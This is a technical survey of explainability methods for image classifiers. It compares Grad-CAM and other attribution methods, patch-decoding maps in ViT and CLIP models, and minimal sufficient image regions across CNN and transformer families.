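The robustness test adds slight noise to the image and measures how much the heatmap changes relative to its original magnitude, so lower scores are better. Grad-CAM++ scores better than plain Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 (0.19 versus 0.27) but worse on ViT-B/16 (17.18 versus 1.94).

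Grad-CAM++ gives every position its own weight, computed as a ratio of higher-order derivatives. Nishankar's team argues that global attention can bring the denominator close to zero, which makes the weights very large. A second run on 100 images fits this explanation. The median score on ViT-B/16 was 2.0, but the worst image reached 523, and on MaxViT the method produced no usable map for 78 images. The same run used a different implementation, and plain Grad-CAM's average on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27, so software details can change a robustness score sevenfold.

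Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat, and a map that hardly changes with the image will be stable. Its maps scored 0.64 in the pointing game, close to chance.

Faithfulness correlation, a common measure, did not separate the methods. The measure changes a random set of 224 pixels, repeats this 20 times per image, and correlates the attribution of the changed pixels with the change in the output. Average scores lay between −0.072 and 0.085 across all networks and methods. A Friedman test, which checks whether some methods consistently rank above others across the eight networks, gave p = 0.57.

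The settings probably explain this. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so each trial changes less than half a percent of them. Such small, scattered changes may hardly affect the prediction. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23, and the scores for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, so the test evidently measured almost nothing but chance. A second measure, the faithfulness estimate, did slightly better (p = 0.011), but the result was not significant after correction for five tests.

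Another possible cause is that the researchers took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. If a patch of grass lowers the score for "dog", a signed map can give it a negative value, but taking the absolute value makes it look like evidence for the dog. In the patch-deletion test, the better methods did worse with absolute values.

### Checks on the published scores

The study reports using 1,000 images for every measure, but some of its box scores look as if they came from far fewer. On PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT-v2 and the two EfficientViTs, 53 of the 55 scores have an even second decimal, such as 0.88 or 0.92. About half should be odd with 1,000 images, whereas scores from 50 images would all be multiples of 0.02.

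The faithfulness correlations are consistent with this. For these five networks, the averages scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.035. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.23/√1000 = 0.007 with 1,000 images and 0.23/√50 = 0.033 with 50.

If these columns were computed from only 50 images, a score of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.04. Nine of the eleven methods score between 0.88 and 0.92 on MobileViT-v2, so their order there would be mostly noise, which tends to lower the correlation between rankings. Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT is far too large to be noise.

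Other entries also need checking. Outside ResNet-50, all of GradientSHAP's robustness and concentration scores have a zero in the third decimal place, so they may be rounded or provisional. SmoothGrad is listed as taking 21 milliseconds and a single gradient as taking 32, even though SmoothGrad averages several gradients.

The study's design also limits its conclusions. The researchers ran the random methods with one seed and tested only one or two networks per family, each with 9 to 88 million weights. They acknowledge that this doesn't separate the effects of architecture from those of size, but it doesn't separate them from the effects of training recipe either.

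### What "Grad-CAM on a transformer" means

Grad-CAM, the method that transfers worst, is also the least clearly defined on transformers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Of these, 101 cited only CNN versions of the method, and just 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that had adapted it.

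A researcher has to choose a layer, a place within that layer and a way to average the gradients. For ViT-B/16, Wall and colleagues show 13 options in each of 12 layers, or 156 maps for one picture of a terrier. Some maps highlight the dog, while others highlight mostly the background. In the last layer, several are nearly blank because the patches no longer influence the class score.

This choice may explain a conflict with Nishankar's results. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared five attribution methods on nine CNNs and two ViTs. Its main score is the share of the heatmap's K brightest pixels that lie inside the object's mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. On pictures of cats and dogs, Grad-CAM came first on all nine CNNs and last on both ViTs. It scored 0.46 on a pretrained ResNet-50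 and 0.31 on ViT-B/16; chance is about 0.30.

Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM performed best on ViT-B/16 among the six methods with mask scores. They read the patch vectors at the start of the last block, before its attention step. Cedro and Chlebus read them after that step, when the patches of a standard ViT can no longer affect the prediction, so the low Grad-CAM score they reported is weak evidence that the method fails on ViTs in general. Their two ViTs were also pretrained on 14 million images, while seven of their nine CNNs started from random weights.

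The best method also changed with the dataset, and in this comparison the dataset affected it more than the network family did. On chest X-rays of COVID patients, feature permutation ranked first for both ViTs and seven of the nine CNNs. This method replaces a patch with the same patch from other images and measures the drop in performance.

Other studies also report poor Grad-CAM maps on transformers. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes most of its ViT maps as nonsensical and worse than its CNN maps. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), Grad-CAM scored 0.492 in a deletion test on a small ViT, about the same as a random map (0.480; lower is better). Attention rollout did much better on the same network, at 0.221. But Grad-CAM scored no better on the study's CNNs (0.495 to 0.525), so the transformer architecture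 can't fully explain its poor score. Rollout's success is also hard to reconcile with its near-chance result in Nishankar's pointing game, unless a ViT relies on regions outside the object or the two tests measure different things.

### The conflict with earlier findings of stability

Two studies from 2024 found more agreement between families. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), the larger of the two, ranked 17 methods with 20 measures in a benchmark called LATEC. Its image tests covered two CNNs and one transformer on three datasets. The rankings mostly carried over, except for those of class-activation methods and layer-wise relevance propagation.

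Their tables can be compared with the 2026 figures. For the 14 methods that run on both families, the rank correlation between average faithfulness on the CNNs and on the transformer is about 0.7. It rises to about 0.85 without the three class-activation methods. Grad-CAM drops from third on the CNNs to the middle of the list on the transformer, and Grad-CAM++ from fourth to eleventh. Expected Gradients, another name for GradientSHAP, ranks first on both.

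The same methods therefore transfer badly in both LATEC and Nishankar's benchmark. LATEC's correlations may be higher because it averages about ten faithfulness measures over three datasets, which removes much of the noise, and because it included no network with linear attention.

In the other 2024 study, the patch-deletion test, Hesse and colleagues described the ranking of methods as "fairly stable" across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They didn't test EfficientViT, which accounts for most of the disagreement in the 2026 study. For the two networks that both studies tested, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the correlation in the pointing game is 0.48, or 0.73 without Grad-CAM++, so the two studies conflict less on comparable networks than their conclusions suggest.

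The patch-deletion test and the pointing game also measure different things. A map that correctly highlights the background, like the snow in the sled dog example, can do well in the patch-deletion test but fails the pointing game. SmoothGrad has the best average rank in Nishankar's pointing game, but on ResNet-50 it lowered the patch-deletion score of every method that Hesse and colleagues combined it with. SmoothGrad averages maps over noisy copies of the image, which may make them better at marking the object but less accurate about the network.

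Picard and colleagues found that the replacement pixels in ordinary deletion tests affect the ranking of attribution methods on a ViT too, so we should expect some disagreement between two networks' rankings whatever their architectures.

Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by using a different method for each family. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses Grad-CAM for CNNs and relevance propagation for transformers, and finds that the transformers' maps highlight smaller, better-defined regions. But the transformer maps have four times as many cells as the Grad-CAM maps, so they could look sharper even if both networks used the same parts of the image.

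## Reading class predictions from the patches of dozens of transformers

Patch decoding applies a ViT's final classification step to every patch. It needs no separate attribution method, and one run of the network gives a map for any class. In October 2026, Schaffer and colleagues used it to compare 25 ViT classifiers and 39 image-text models.

### From the logit lens to image patches

The idea comes from language models. A model like GPT-2 keeps a vector for each position in the text, updates it layer by layer, and multiplies the final version by a matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the intermediate vectors and called the method the logit lens. Early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and later layers gradually approached the final prediction.

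The lens works if a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer. Shortcut connections encourage this, because each layer only adds a change to its input. But nostalgebraist conceded that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still make the same predictions, and the lens would then produce nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the plain lens fails on some language models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that even when the lens works, it finds information that is present at a layer but that the model may not use.

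*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) applied the method to image patches. If x is a patch's vector and E is the matrix in the classification head, the patch's class scores are Ex. Language model training applies the output matrix at every position, but standard ViT classifier training applies E only to the class token, so the patch scores need not be meaningful.

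Individual patches often predict the correct class. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, the correct class out of 1,000 had the highest score on 67% of patches, compared with 61% for ViT-B/32 and 52% for a variant whose head uses the average of all patches instead of a class token.

A patch's scores also depend on information from other patches. When Vilas and colleagues stopped the patches of ViT-B/32 from exchanging information, the share of patches that scored the correct class highest fell from 61% to 0.12%. In the intact network, the share was 72% for object patches and 56% for background patches. When they removed the object patches from the input, the share among the remaining patches was still 39%. Background patches can therefore score highly for the correct class because they have received information about the object, or because the background itself suggests the class.

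### The share of aligned images

Schaffer's team tested the models on PartImageNet++, a set of ImageNet photographs with object masks. A patch counts as part of the object if more than half of its pixels lie inside the mask. For a classifier, the patch's score is the head's raw score for the true class. For an image-text model, it is the cosine similarity between the patch and a sentence such as "a photo of an elephant".

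If S_obj and S_bg are an image's average scores on the object and the background, a model's overall score is

A = the share of images with S_obj > S_bg.

The researchers call a classifier aligned if A is at least 66.7%, inverted if A is below 33.3%, and unexplainable otherwise. Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, four were inverted and two were unexplainable.

### Same architecture, opposite patterns

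The table compares classifiers that share an architecture. The AugReg models come from *How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021), a study of data augmentation and regularisation (measures against overfitting). DeiT is another recipe for training ViTs on ImageNet without a larger dataset. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights that can change slightly without increasing the training loss much. Every model in the table was trained only on standard ImageNet, except the AugReg ViT-Ti/16, which was first trained on a larger version.

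| Architecture | Recipe | A | Accuracy on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 | AugReg | 70.5% | 82.2% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | DeiT | 4.1% | 78.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | AugReg | 98.4% | 89.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | DeiT | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | AugReg | 98.7% | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | DeiT | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Sharpness-aware | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | AugReg | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | Sharpness-aware | 14.4% | 89.1% |

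The two versions of ViT-S/16 are almost equally accurate, but object patches outscore the background in 98.4% of images with AugReg and 1.4% with DeiT. The figure is also 98.4% for a second AugReg version first trained on the larger ImageNet, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The inverted ViT-B/16 is slightly more accurate than the AugReg version. Architecture and accuracy therefore don't determine the pattern.

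The training recipe also doesn't fully determine whether the maps are inverted or aligned, because DeiT produced inverted maps in the two smaller networks and aligned ones in ViT-B/16. The public models also come from separate training runs that may differ in other settings, so the table can't isolate the effect of sharpness-aware training.

Classifiers with self-supervised pretraining can have aligned maps. Six of the eight DINOv2 classifiers were aligned, and both exceptions were versions of DINOv2-L. Its share was 63.5% in the standard version and 41.1% in the version with registers, which are extra tokens where the network can store information about the whole image. Registers instead raised the share of the larger DINOv2-g, from 75.6% to 96.8%.

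DINOv2's official head uses the class token and the average of all patches, so the researchers had to put each patch in the class token's place and leave the average unchanged. To check this, they trained new heads that use only the class token. With these heads, A changed by at most 5.1 points, and every model kept its label.

The label "unexplainable" is misleading for DINOv2-L, because its maps differ between animals and other classes. In the second-to-last layer, the maps for animals are inverted and those for other classes show no clear preference. In the last layer, the maps for animals show no clear preference and those for other classes are aligned. A model whose maps were aligned for half the classes and inverted for the other half would have the same overall A as one with random maps, but its maps would be much more predictable.

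### Every image-text model was inverted

All 39 image-text models had inverted maps. The table shows A for some of them in the last two layers. The survey normally uses the second-to-last layer for models that train only the last layer's class token.

| Model | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B/32 | 22.5% | 14.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B/16, least data and training | 13.8% | 16.5% |
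| CLIP-L/14 | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| MetaCLIP-L/14 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B/16, most data and training | 2.2% | 15.2% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | 14.3% |
| MetaCLIP-B/16 | 1.5% | 8.5% |

OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP are later versions of CLIP trained on other collections of captioned images. The survey includes 29 OpenCLIP models from a study that varied network size, dataset size and training length. Their shares range from 2.0% to 13.8%. Schaffer and colleagues report that more data and longer training strengthened the inversion. This fits the B/16 models well, but the trend is weaker in the other sizes. For example, the L/14 models trained on 400 million images had a share of 6.1% after the shortest run and 7.7% after the longest.

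One possible cause of the inversion is CLIP's training loss, which makes all the captions in a batch compete for each image. SigLIP's loss judges each image-caption pair separately. The public SigLIP models have no class token, so the researchers trained their own SigLIP-B/32 with one, on 400 million captioned images. This model was also inverted, so inversion doesn't require competition between captions. But its 22.5% is well above the 5.7% to 9.4% of OpenCLIP models with the same architecture and training data, so the loss may affect how strong the inversion is.

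Before the survey, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, had found the inversion of CLIP's maps in three CLIP ViTs and two CLIP ResNets. The pattern isn't limited to transformers, since the ResNets are CNNs, although CLIP adds an attention layer at the end.

An inverted model can still have features that people understand. In the click task, participants located CLIP's sparse features about as well as those of a supervised ViT-S. They did worst on DINOv2's features, although the DINOv2 classifier of the same size has aligned maps.

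### Experiments with synthetic images

Public models differ in too many ways to show what causes the pattern, so Schaffer's team trained hundreds of small 12-layer ViTs on artificial images of 20 by 20 pixels. Each image is random noise except for the object, an 8 by 8 square at a random position. In the classification task, the object's pixels vary around a pattern specific to its class. In the image-text task, a list of 16 numbers derived from the object replaces the caption.

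In either task, the background contains no information about the class, so a successful model has to use the object. The researchers varied the difficulty mainly by changing the ratio of the object's standard deviation to the background's. They trained each of 147 configurations from three random starting points and excluded 11 failed runs, leaving 198 classifiers and 232 image-text models.

| Object's variation compared with the background's | Most classifiers | Most image-text models |
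|---|---|---|
| Much smaller | Aligned | Inverted |
| About equal | Unexplainable | Aligned |
| Much larger | Inverted | Inverted |

Either kind of training can thus produce aligned or inverted maps, depending on the data. The same trends appeared in a harder classification task and in image-text models with only six layers. Nearly all the classifiers at the two extremes were close to 100% accurate, so failed training doesn't explain the inverted maps.

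These tendencies had many exceptions. In one image-text configuration, the three starting points produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model, even though the data and settings were identical.

This matters for the public classifiers because there is usually only one trained model for each recipe and size, so another run of DeiT-S might come out aligned. Chance is unlikely to explain the inversion in the image-text models, since all 29 OpenCLIP runs were inverted, but the experiments don't identify the cause. Real photographs have no obvious equivalent of the noise ratio, and their backgrounds often do contain clues to the class.

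### One optimal rule with three kinds of map

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a small transformer can classify optimally with any of the three patterns. In their proof, an "image" is a row of N numbers. One position, chosen at random, holds an object whose value is drawn from a normal distribution specific to its class. The others hold background values drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero.

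For a given class, let eₙ be the evidence at position n. Up to a constant factor, this is how many times more likely the value there would be if it came from an object of that class than from the background. The object could be anywhere, so the optimal classifier adds up the evidence,

v = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N,

and gives the class the score log v + β, where β is a constant for the class.

The transformer computes this in one layer:

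1. Each patch token holds its evidence eₙ for every class, and the class token holds zero.
2. Attention gives all tokens equal weight and adds αv to each of them, where α is a number set by the network's weights. The class token now holds αv, and patch n holds eₙ + αv.
3. The head divides by α, takes the logarithm and adds β.

The class token's score is log v + β whatever the value of α, but the score of patch n is

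log(eₙ/α + v) + β.

Patches with more evidence get higher scores if α is positive and lower scores if α is −1 or lower. The theorem excludes values between −1 and 0 because they could require the logarithm of a negative number. As α grows in either direction, all the patch scores approach the class token's score.

Suppose the object patch has evidence 6 for the true class, each of four background patches has evidence 1, and β is zero. Then v is 10.

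| α | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.77 | 2.40 |
| −1 | 2.30 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.30 |

The three networks make identical predictions on every image, so any training loss based on those predictions is the same for all three. Similarly, in Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment, the units of two networks with the same outputs matched very different numbers of concepts.

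The proof shows what is possible but doesn't predict what training will produce. It covers a single layer, and the patch scores come from a point where the patches no longer affect the prediction. In the second-to-last layer of a real ViT, the patches still affect it because the class token draws on them in the last layer. The logarithm in the head is also unusual. The researchers show that a linear head chooses the same classes and allows the same three patterns, but its probabilities are no longer exact.

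### Does an inverted model ignore the object?

A model can produce an inverted map even when it classifies by the object, so an inverted map alone does not show that the model classifies by the background. In the proof, when α = −1, the object patch has the lowest score although it contains all the useful information in the image and the model uses that information perfectly.

The inverted classifiers give some support for this in real networks. In DeiT-S/16, the average cosine similarity between a patch and the true class's weights was −0.23 on the object and −0.02 on the background, so object patches point away from the class while background patches are nearly neutral. The similarity scores do separate the object from its surroundings, but with the opposite sign from the one people expect. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so length can't be the cause of the inversion.

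Li and colleagues showed that CLIP's inverted maps can be reversed without any training, so CLIP already contains the information needed to locate the object. Ordinary attention determines how much each patch draws on the others by comparing two different transformations of their vectors, called queries and keys. In the last layer, they instead compared the vectors being mixed with one another, so that each patch draws mainly on patches similar to itself. With every map rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the object's average minus the background's rose from −16.7 to 29.1 for ViT-B/16 on a dataset of everyday scenes.

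Hiding patches is a more direct way to test what a model uses. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, ranked the patches of a supervised ViT-B/16 by their similarity to the class token. The most similar ones were mostly in the background. Hiding more than half of the patches in the input image, starting with the most similar, did not reduce accuracy, but hiding the least similar ones reduced it sharply. The researchers conclude that information about the object spreads into background patches during processing, so a background patch's high similarity to the class token doesn't mean the model needs that part of the image.

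Their ranking differs from patch decoding, which compares patches with a class's weights, and the difference can be large. In Shi and colleagues' test, the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the object's box in 42.7% of images for the supervised ViT and 39.8% for a CLIP ViT. The two models score similarly on this measure, but patch decoding puts them at opposite extremes. Schaffer's team didn't run a deletion test on the inverted models, so some of them may still rely heavily on the background.

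A poor map can also result from the reading method. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that earlier methods found fewer than 20% of image tokens interpretable in some language models that accept images, while a new method found 60% to 85% interpretable in most of the models tested.

### Layers, gaps and shifts in the scores

The choice of layer hardly affects the models' labels but does affect their ranking. In both ViT-B/16 and CLIP, the early layers show no clear pattern, and the alignment or inversion develops with depth. Every model that the researchers tested in both of the last two layers had the same label in each. But CLIP-B/16 is more inverted than MetaCLIP-L/14 in the second-to-last layer (2.0% against 3.2%) and much less inverted in the last (14.3% against 2.6%).

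A larger problem is that A counts only which side scores higher, not by how much. DeiT-Ti and the sharpness-aware ViT-B/16 have similar shares, at 4.1% and 6.4%, but the average gap in cosine similarity between object and background is about 0.17 in DeiT-Ti and 0.05 in the ViT-B/16.

The measure also conflicts with the theorem, under which a map is unexplainable when the gap vanishes. In the worked example with α = 100, the object patch leads by only 0.005, but the image still counts as aligned under A, so a model with almost flat maps could score 100%. Li and colleagues' difference in average scores does measure the gap, although rescaling each map first can make a nearly flat one look sharp.

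The true class's score can also be misleading on its own. Suppose that in an image of a dog, an object patch scores −4 for "dog" and −9 for "cat", and a background patch scores −1 for both. If these were the only classes, the object patch would give "dog" a probability of 99% and the background patch would give it 50%. The image would still count as inverted, because −4 is lower than −1.

This could affect the four inverted classifiers, whose average scores for the true class are negative on both object and background. The cosine similarity check doesn't rule it out, because the weights of all classes may share a direction. Something similar happens in CLIP, where Li and colleagues found that the map for a real label closely resembles the map for an empty text. Subtracting each patch's average score over all classes would remove such shifts and might change some of the survey's labels.

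## How much of an image each model family needs

One way to test how much of an image a model needs, which patch scores can't show, is to hide most of the image and check whether the model still makes the same prediction. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) applies this test to 5,000 ImageNet images for each of 13 models. It compares how the model families use evidence but doesn't rank any family as more interpretable.

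### Sufficient regions and their subsets

Jiang and colleagues divide each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and replace the hidden patches with a heavily blurred copy of the image. A set of patches N is a minimal sufficient explanation if

f(N) ≥ 0.9 · f(I)

and no smaller set inside N reaches that level. Here f(I) is the model's confidence in its predicted class on the full image, and f(N) is its confidence when only N is sharp. There are far too many combinations of 49 patches to test them all, so the program uses a beam search, which pursues only the five most promising combinations at each step. It usually finds several minimal sets per image.

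**Sub-explanation counting** measures how quickly confidence falls as patches are removed from each minimal set. The program removes them one at a time, stopping when confidence drops below half its value on the full image. It then counts the reduced sets that keep at least 80%, 70%, 60% or 50% of the original confidence.

Suppose a picture of a bird has four patches, showing the head, wing, tail and feet, and two models are 100% confident when given the whole picture. Model A adds up evidence, with the head, wing and tail contributing 0.32 each and the feet 0.04. With part of the picture hidden, Model B has a confidence of 0.95 if the head and wing are both visible or the tail and feet are both visible, and 0.10 otherwise.

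| Visible patches | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Head, wing, tail | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Head, wing | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Head, tail | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Tail, feet | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Head | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Model A has one minimal set (head, wing and tail). Each of the three pairs in that set keeps 64% of the confidence, so all three count as sub-explanations at the 50% level. Model B has two minimal sets of two patches each and no sub-explanations, because removing either patch from a set leaves less than 50% of the confidence.

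Jiang and colleagues call A's behaviour **compositional** because its confidence comes from many parts of the image and falls gradually as they are removed. They call B's behaviour **disjunctive** because any one of several small combinations of parts is enough. Both models can still classify the image when the head is hidden, though A's confidence drops to 0.68, while B relies on the tail and feet.

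### Where the families fall

The table shows averages per image for eight of the models. The distilled transformers learned partly by imitating the outputs of a CNN.

| Model | Type | Minimal sets | Patches per set | Sub-explanations, 80% level | Sub-explanations, 50% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Older CNN | 6.9 | 7.2 | 27 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | Older CNN | 6.8 | 7.3 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet-50 C2 | CNN, newer recipe | 11.0 | 5.9 | 89 | 569 |
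| ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt | 10.3 | 6.1 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Distilled transformer | 10.2 | 5.8 | 58 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 | Distilled transformer | 12.6 | 5.5 | 55 | 254 |

ConvNeXt and the ordinary transformers are the most compositional. The newer CNNs and the distilled transformers are more disjunctive, with a larger number of minimal sets and fewer patches in each. A model can be both compositional and disjunctive, since ConvNeXt has thousands of sub-explanations and also many small minimal sets.

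How much of an image a model needs depends as much on training as on architecture. Distillation cut DeiT-S's sub-explanations by four fifths, and newer training recipes raised ResNet-50's minimal sets from 6.8 to between 9.5 and 11.0.

The contrast at the 50% level is too large to come from random differences between training runs. Three Swin-Ts trained from different starting points averaged 6,349 sub-explanations, with a standard deviation of 488. A ResNet-50 with a modern recipe averaged 214, with a standard deviation of 68. At the 80% level the groups overlap. DeiT-S has 72 sub-explanations, fewer than the 194 for another ResNet-50 with a newer recipe.

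The averages are also a poor guide to a typical image. A set of eight patches has 2⁸ − 2 = 254 smaller non-empty subsets, so 8.9 such sets would give at most about 2,260 sub-explanations, but Swin-T averages 7,268. Unless the program counted some subsets more than once, over two thirds of them must come from sets of more than eight patches. Jiang and colleagues note that all the networks use similar features on many images, and that the trends appear only over a large dataset.

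### The effect of normalisation

Jiang's team retrained ConvNeXt and Swin with altered designs to find out why both have so many sub-explanations. They shrank ConvNeXt's filters from 7 by 7 to 3 by 3 and Swin's attention windows from 7 by 7 to 4 by 4 patches in the first two stages. Then they replaced layer normalisation with group or batch normalisation.

| Version | ConvNeXt-T, 50% level | Swin-T, 50% level |
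|---|---|---|
| Original, with layer normalisation | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Smaller filters or windows | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Smaller, with group normalisation | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Smaller, with batch normalisation | 673 | 943 |

Switching from layer to batch normalisation removed 78% of the sub-explanations in both networks and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. This is probably because batch normalisation, unlike the other two kinds, treats each channel separately, so a few channels can have much larger activations than the rest and dominate the prediction. Activations in the last block of both networks fit this explanation.

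Normalisation can't be the only cause, because distillation reduced the count in transformers that kept layer normalisation. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that batch normalisation makes networks more disjunctive, but the ConvNeXt results support this only when batch normalisation is compared with group normalisation. The small-filter ConvNeXt had 9.31 minimal sets per image with either layer or batch normalisation, and the sets were almost the same size (6.56 and 6.50 patches).

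If a model roughly adds up its evidence, it should be easier for a heatmap to predict the effect of deleting a patch. This may help explain why removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 improved every attribution method's patch-deletion score in Hesse and colleagues' study, although neither study tested the connection.

### Testing one model on another's regions

Two models could need equally large regions but look at different things. **Cross-testing** takes a heatmap made for one model and uses it to reveal the image to another. Jiang and colleagues made the heatmaps with iGOS++, which searches for a mask that preserves or destroys a prediction. They ran an insertion test on the second model, starting from a blurred image, and averaged its confidence over the steps. If this average is s, the score is

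(s − b) / (t − b),

where t is the second model's average confidence on full images and b its average on fully blurred ones.

VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-T both score about 0.95 on their own heatmaps. VGG-19's heatmaps score 0.82 on ConvNeXt-T, but ConvNeXt-T's score only 0.65 on VGG-19. Jiang and colleagues infer that older CNNs use fewer features, most of which newer networks also use. Training probably explains part of the asymmetry. ConvNeXt-T's heatmaps score 0.72 on the older ResNet-50 and 0.75 to 0.77 on ResNet-50s trained with newer recipes, which may classify partly blurred images better.

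Scores between different families are mostly around 0.8. Even two Swin-Ts from different training runs average only 0.87 on each other's heatmaps, so part of the difference between families would appear between any two trained networks.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, compared where the regions lie. For each image, they optimised a small mask that preserves the model's class probability. The masks for ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-T had an IoU of only 0.13, compared with about 0.6 for masks from repeated searches on the same model. They conclude that the two architectures rely on different evidence.

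Their transfer test complicates this conclusion. The top 10% of pixels from the ViT's masks gave the correct class an average probability of 59% on the ViT and 54% on ConvNeXt-T. ConvNeXt-T can evidently use much of the evidence in the ViT's regions, even though the search run on ConvNeXt-T selects others. However, randomly scattered pixels achieved 44% on ConvNeXt-T, only 10 percentage points less than the ViT's pixels. The test fills hidden pixels by interpolating between visible ones, so an even scatter reproduces a rough version of the whole image.

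### Minimal pixel sets in 15 models

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) object that Jiang's method uses sets of whole patches, which contain pixels the model doesn't need, and that a set can pass the 90% threshold without producing the original class. If the model gives the original class a confidence of 0.40 on the full image, a set that scores 0.36 for that class passes even if another class scores 0.50.

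They instead looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the predicted class on top, using a tool called ReX:

1. Divide the image into four regions and cover different combinations of them with a constant value.
2. Keep the combinations that preserve the predicted class, and split their regions into smaller ones.
3. Repeat this from 20 random starting divisions, and rank the pixels by their estimated responsibility for the class.
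4. Add pixels to a blank image in this order until the model predicts the original class.

The resulting set is approximately minimal, because finding the exact minimum would take far too long. Kelly and colleagues applied ReX to three timm models from each of five families. The table gives the average set size, as a share of the image, across 500 validation images.

| Family | Range across the three models | Correct predictions, family average | Wrong predictions, family average |
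|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 11.8% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 13.4% | 16.9% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 23.4% | 26.6% |

ConvNeXt is a CNN and EVA is a ViT with a different pretraining recipe, yet both need a similarly small share of the image. Whether a model uses convolution or attention therefore doesn't determine how much it needs. The models also differ in size, pretraining data and input resolution, so the study can't show which of these determines the share. Resolution could matter because the same number of pixels is a smaller share of a larger input.

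Sets from different families overlap little. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It ranged from 0.14 between EVA Giant and Inception V4 to 0.30 between ConvNeXt and ViT Large.

Unequal set sizes explain part of this. If EVA's set covers 5.2% of the image and Inception's 22.4%, the coefficient can't exceed 0.38 even when one set lies entirely inside the other. Size doesn't explain the coefficient of 0.29 between EVA and ConvNeXt, whose sets are about equally large. However, an image can contain several separate sets, and the study kept only the top-ranked one for each image. It also ran ReX with a single random seed. Without repeated searches on the same model, it's hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

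Wrong predictions had larger sets than correct ones in all 15 models. After adjusting for differences between models, Kelly and colleagues estimate the gap at 2.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4. They suggest using set size as an extra check on predictions, but acknowledge that the effect may be too small to be useful.

In *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024) found a stronger relationship by counting sufficient regions instead of measuring them. Their program finds one sufficient region, hides it, and searches the rest of the image for another, repeating until none remains. ResNet-101 correctly classified 54% of ImageNet validation images with one sufficient region, 81% of those with two and 94% of those with ten or more.

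Kawano and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the average number of regions and accuracy across a range of CNNs and transformers. The corresponding correlation for minimal sets in Jiang and colleagues' 13 models is only about 0.56. Jiang's minimal sets can overlap, and most of the models have similar accuracy, whereas Kawano and colleagues included much weaker networks such as AlexNet.

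### How the search and the fill change the results

Jiang and colleagues repeated their count on four models with the hidden patches set to zero, which they call grey, instead of blurred.

| Model | Patches per set, blur | Patches per set, grey | Sub-explanations (50%), blur | Sub-explanations (50%), grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 297 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5,360 | 769 |
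| Swin-T | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7,268 | 1,374 |
| LeViT-256 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 254 | 235 |

Swin-T needs more patches than ResNet-50 with blur but fewer with grey. With grey, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are still the most compositional, but ConvNeXt-T's lead over ResNet-50 shrinks from a factor of 18 to about 3. Much of their gradual loss of confidence may therefore come from using the colours and rough shapes that remain in the blur.

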